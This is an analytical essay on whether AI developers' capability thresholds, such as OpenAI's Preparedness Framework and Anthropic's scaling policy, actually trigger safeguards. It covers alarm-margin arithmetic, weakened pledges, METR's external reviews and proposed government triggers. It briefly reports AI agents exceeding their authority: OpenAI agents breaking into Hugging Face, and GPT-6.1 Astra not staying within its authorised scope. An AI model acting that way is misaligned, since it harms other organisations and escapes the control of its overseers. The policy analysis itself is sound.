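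The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open new routes to harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. For self-improvement, High means that the model helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. An internal group reviews the test results, and OpenAI's leaders make the decision.

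### Why the rule still needs a forecast

An if-then commitment seems to replace forecasting with measurement, but a developer still has to decide how far below the dangerous level to set the alarm. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of D, horizons double every d months, the developer tests every i months, and safeguards take b months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody notices for i months, and the safeguards take another b months. The alarm therefore has to sound at

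D / 2^((i + b)/d)

If the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every four months and tests are three months apart, the trigger must be set at 1/1.7 of the dangerous level, even if the safeguards are ready to switch on. If the safeguards take six months to build, it must be set at about 1/4.8. For a model that becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours, the trigger would be 99 hours if the safeguards are ready and 35 hours if they still have to be built.

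| Doubling time | Safeguards ready | Safeguards take 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1/1.3 | 1/2.4 |
| 4 months | 1/1.7 | 1/4.8 |
| 2 months | 1/2.8 | 1/23 |

The doubling time in this calculation is a forecast. A developer who expected seven months would set the alarm at about 68 hours. If horizons instead doubled every four months, they would grow from 68 to 167 hours in about five months, and the safeguards could arrive nearly four months late. The problem is worse when the dangerous ability is AI research, because a model that approaches the threshold may shorten the doubling time.

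The measurement error can be larger than the whole margin. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the upper end of the interval was 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate. A developer could allow for this by lowering the alarm threshold further, but then obviously harmless models would trigger it, and the developer would still have to spend money on them.

Preparing safeguards early helps more than testing often. A developer that tests every three months has to set its alarm threshold at about 21% of the dangerous level. Testing weekly would let it raise the threshold to about 34%. Building the safeguards beforehand, while still testing every three months, would let it raise the threshold to about 59%. But a developer that builds safeguards before a test shows they are needed is relying on a forecast.

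### What happened to Anthropic's early promises

The first important case of a rule being triggered came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices to make biological weapons. The company judged its own test and released the model with ASL-3 protections, as it had promised. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, so the rule may have been triggered early, as should sometimes happen when a rule has a safety margin.

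But a developer can take the action it promised and still not get the intended protection. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and had now somewhat raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated that risk as low.

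Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including detailed tests for warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but without those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had published the change, but the main list of revisions left it out, so readers had to find it in a marked-up document. For a planner, the missing tests matter more than how the change was announced, because they were meant to give warning before any model reached ASL-4.

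Anthropic then dropped its pledge to pause. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, built around "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

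Kaplan's reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, because one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on. Even Tech Trenches, which is very critical of Anthropic, agrees. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, and a pledge that lapses under fierce competition will probably lapse when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

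In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its High threshold for cyber ability, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical threshold, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

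On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing Astra two days later but restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The test gave a few weeks' warning, OpenAI judged the result itself, and the company acted while the model was still in development, as its framework requires. This is the best evidence in 2026 that a capability threshold can change what a company does. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, before the company said that Astra might be Critical, so it is hard to tell how much of the August pause was due to the framework and how much to an embarrassing attack on another company. Only about seven months separated the High and Critical ratings, which leaves little time to design safeguards after the High rating.

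A second threshold was crossed in the autumn. *2027*, a post by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that in its system card of 17 November, OpenAI rated two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cyber ability and High for biological and chemical weapons. Astra was also the first model with a High rating for self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company. In a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Astra cut the training time by an average of 43%, and Sol by 15%. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security.

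OpenAI again made the judgement itself and reported doing what the framework requires, but the timing of the rating is less reassuring. A rating on release day can still be useful for a model that can hack, because such a model does most of its harm after release. But a model that speeds up AI research has its effect inside the company, where staff may use it for weeks or months before release. By August, OpenAI's research organisation was already running agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and in September the company announced its "automated research intern". The November rating therefore mostly confirmed a change that had already happened in how the company worked.

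### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic now publishes risk reports that compare its models with its own thresholds. In February 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on that evidence alone. One weakness was that Anthropic had counted a staff member who skipped a survey question as having answered no. METR accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The published argument therefore didn't establish the rating, although the rating appears to be right.

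By August, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability had saturated, so the scores could no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. Its August report rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with less conviction than before, according to rud.is. The report relied more on estimates of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, and the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled that speed.

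In November METR disagreed in part. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a comment quoted by Zvi that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, judging by her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

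Whether she is right depends partly on what Anthropic has to measure. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled and AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On that estimate, Anthropic had reached the threshold by October if it refers to the overall pace, but not if it counts only the increase caused by AI, which brought the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. 80,000 Hours reports that Toby Ord thinks the test scores support an overall pace of only about 1.4 times the old one, after allowing for the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

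A measurement that loose cannot show whether a company is above or below 2, so the result depends on the burden of proof. With Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the companies acted because they could not rule out danger. Anthropic's private August report, which Brinsa quotes, called it "plausible" that AI had already more than doubled the pace of research. If Anthropic had applied the same standard here as it did to biological weapons, that judgement would have triggered the rule. Instead, it estimated the most likely value, which was just under 2.

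The outside review also came late. METR published sixteen weeks after 15 July. If the time horizon of the best models was doubling every four months, it would have nearly doubled by then.

Anthropic's reply was fairly conciliatory. Co-founder McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic gave a fuller answer in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, though accounts of the filing differ. 80,000 Hours reads it as an admission that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, based on the current pace and on what the company expects of its next models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a weaker statement that the company may soon reach the threshold and has not found that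 any current model exceeds it. In both accounts, the assessment rests at least partly on future models.

Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, and might fail to do so again.

### Did the promised action follow?

Anthropic did slow down a little. In its original filing, of 26 October, it disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new base model by more than a month to protect its models better against theft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that Anthropic could improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

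The delay addresses the right danger, since Anthropic had promised, among other steps, to improve its protection against theft by the time it reached the threshold. But 80,000 Hours describes the promised standard as security that can stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and a company could delay a training run by six weeks and still fall well short of it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. It also kept shipping products through the autumn. Tech Trenches does believe something moved, because a company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal trouble. That observation is useful for a government, because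 Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary but the law requires the company to tell investors the truth.

### How much the thresholds bind

Every decision described here began with a company choosing its own tests, interpreting the results and deciding whether its safeguards were adequate. METR's reviews show that a company assessing itself can get the answer roughly right while making errors that an outsider would catch. They don't show what would happen if a company wanted to mislead. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined developer would find hard to game.

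Competition also weakens the rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic would host outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. He also thinks the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's most important threshold is meant to restrain.

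The six-week delay a month later counts somewhat against that reading. So does Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Claude Mythos from February to June. Amodei said that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. This is his own estimate of his company's sacrifice, but few companies would falsely tell investors that they had fallen behind.

Thresholds also tend to change as models approach them. The tests for ASL-4 disappeared as Anthropic reached ASL-3, as did the pledge to pause in the year when a pause might have been necessary. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report replaced some simply worded thresholds with more detailed ones. Such changes can be justified, because the 2023 policy relied on guesses about models nobody had built, and a company that learns its test measures the wrong thing ought to change it.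 Outsiders could tell honest revisions from convenient ones more easily if companies changed thresholds only between models and published what the old wording would have required.

The argument for the rules is that they led to decisions and disclosures that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI delayed work on a model because of its possible capabilities. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic published 186 pages on its own risks in August. Cotra could say that a threshold had been crossed only because Anthropic had set one and given her colleagues access to check.

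I find this defence convincing for disclosure and much less so for restraint. The known pauses lasted weeks, and several followed break-ins by AI agents, whereas if-then rules were supposed to prompt action before such incidents happened. A company that stops for six weeks gives up about a third of a doubling at the recent rate. We don't yet know whether a company would stop for a year because of a test result.

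### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could check between releases whether a model had crossed a threshold, see models that the public doesn't know about, and notice when a test had stopped working.

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn was separate and began earlier, but it gives some idea of what to expect. The terms varied a great deal even within one organisation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, but made no redactions. The METR staff who studied acceleration saw far more, including spending on AI agents and forecasts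 for a future model, but Anthropic redacted most of their best evidence.

So the reviewers with a lot of access could publish much less than those with little access, who could publish everything they wrote. This may be unavoidable, since a company will be more willing to show its secrets to people who can't repeat them. Readers then have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. Zvi reports that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

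An embedded evaluator could shorten the time between a model reaching a threshold and somebody noticing, but it could not make the company act. If safeguards still took six months to build, the margin in the earlier example would fall only from 4.8 to about 2.9. Evaluators would help more if they also checked, well before any alarm, that the safeguards for the next threshold existed and worked. Such a check might have caught an eleven-month gap in a classifier.

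### Triggers for governments

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would make some of these commitments compulsory. Tech Trenches reports that under the proposal, a government agency would set capability thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching safeguards. Frontier developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The law would address the complaint about self-assessment by taking the decision away from the company, and it would also bind competitors.

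In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. It allowed the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. This trigger would come much later than a capability threshold, and by the time a government could prove imminent harm in court, there would probably be no time left to build anything. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but they named no threshold, so nobody can say what would count as breaking that promise.

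Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers with milder consequences. If AI can complete software projects of several weeks or automate more than half of AI research, governments should revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far away. A government can revise a plan without banning anything, so officials have less reason to dispute the result than a company does when a training run is at stake.

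Even these triggers need tighter definitions. Models such as GPT-6 Astra have a 50% horizon of about a working week on tasks with checkable answers. If success falls with task length as it did for earlier models, Astra would complete a three-week project in roughly a quarter of attempts. Officials could disagree about whether that success rate is high enough to fire the trigger. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept rising at the same rate, it would pass 50% in about February 2027. But people still supervise that work, and Sarma and colleagues do not say whether supervised research counts as automated.

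They also think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously, such as time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them, because each is unreliable alone. The companies are best placed to measure how far AI has automated their research, but none wants to be the only one publishing the figures. Governments could solve this problem by requiring all the companies to publish their figures at the same time.

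The official with a testing laboratory to build cannot wait for a trigger before starting construction. If construction takes 36 months, tests run every three months and the horizon doubles every four, the trigger would have to be set at about 1/860 of the dangerous level. If the danger begins at a horizon of one working month, that is a horizon of 12 minutes, which the best models passed some time between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. She can still use triggers to decide when the laboratory's staff should test a model more strictly or ask a company to stop.
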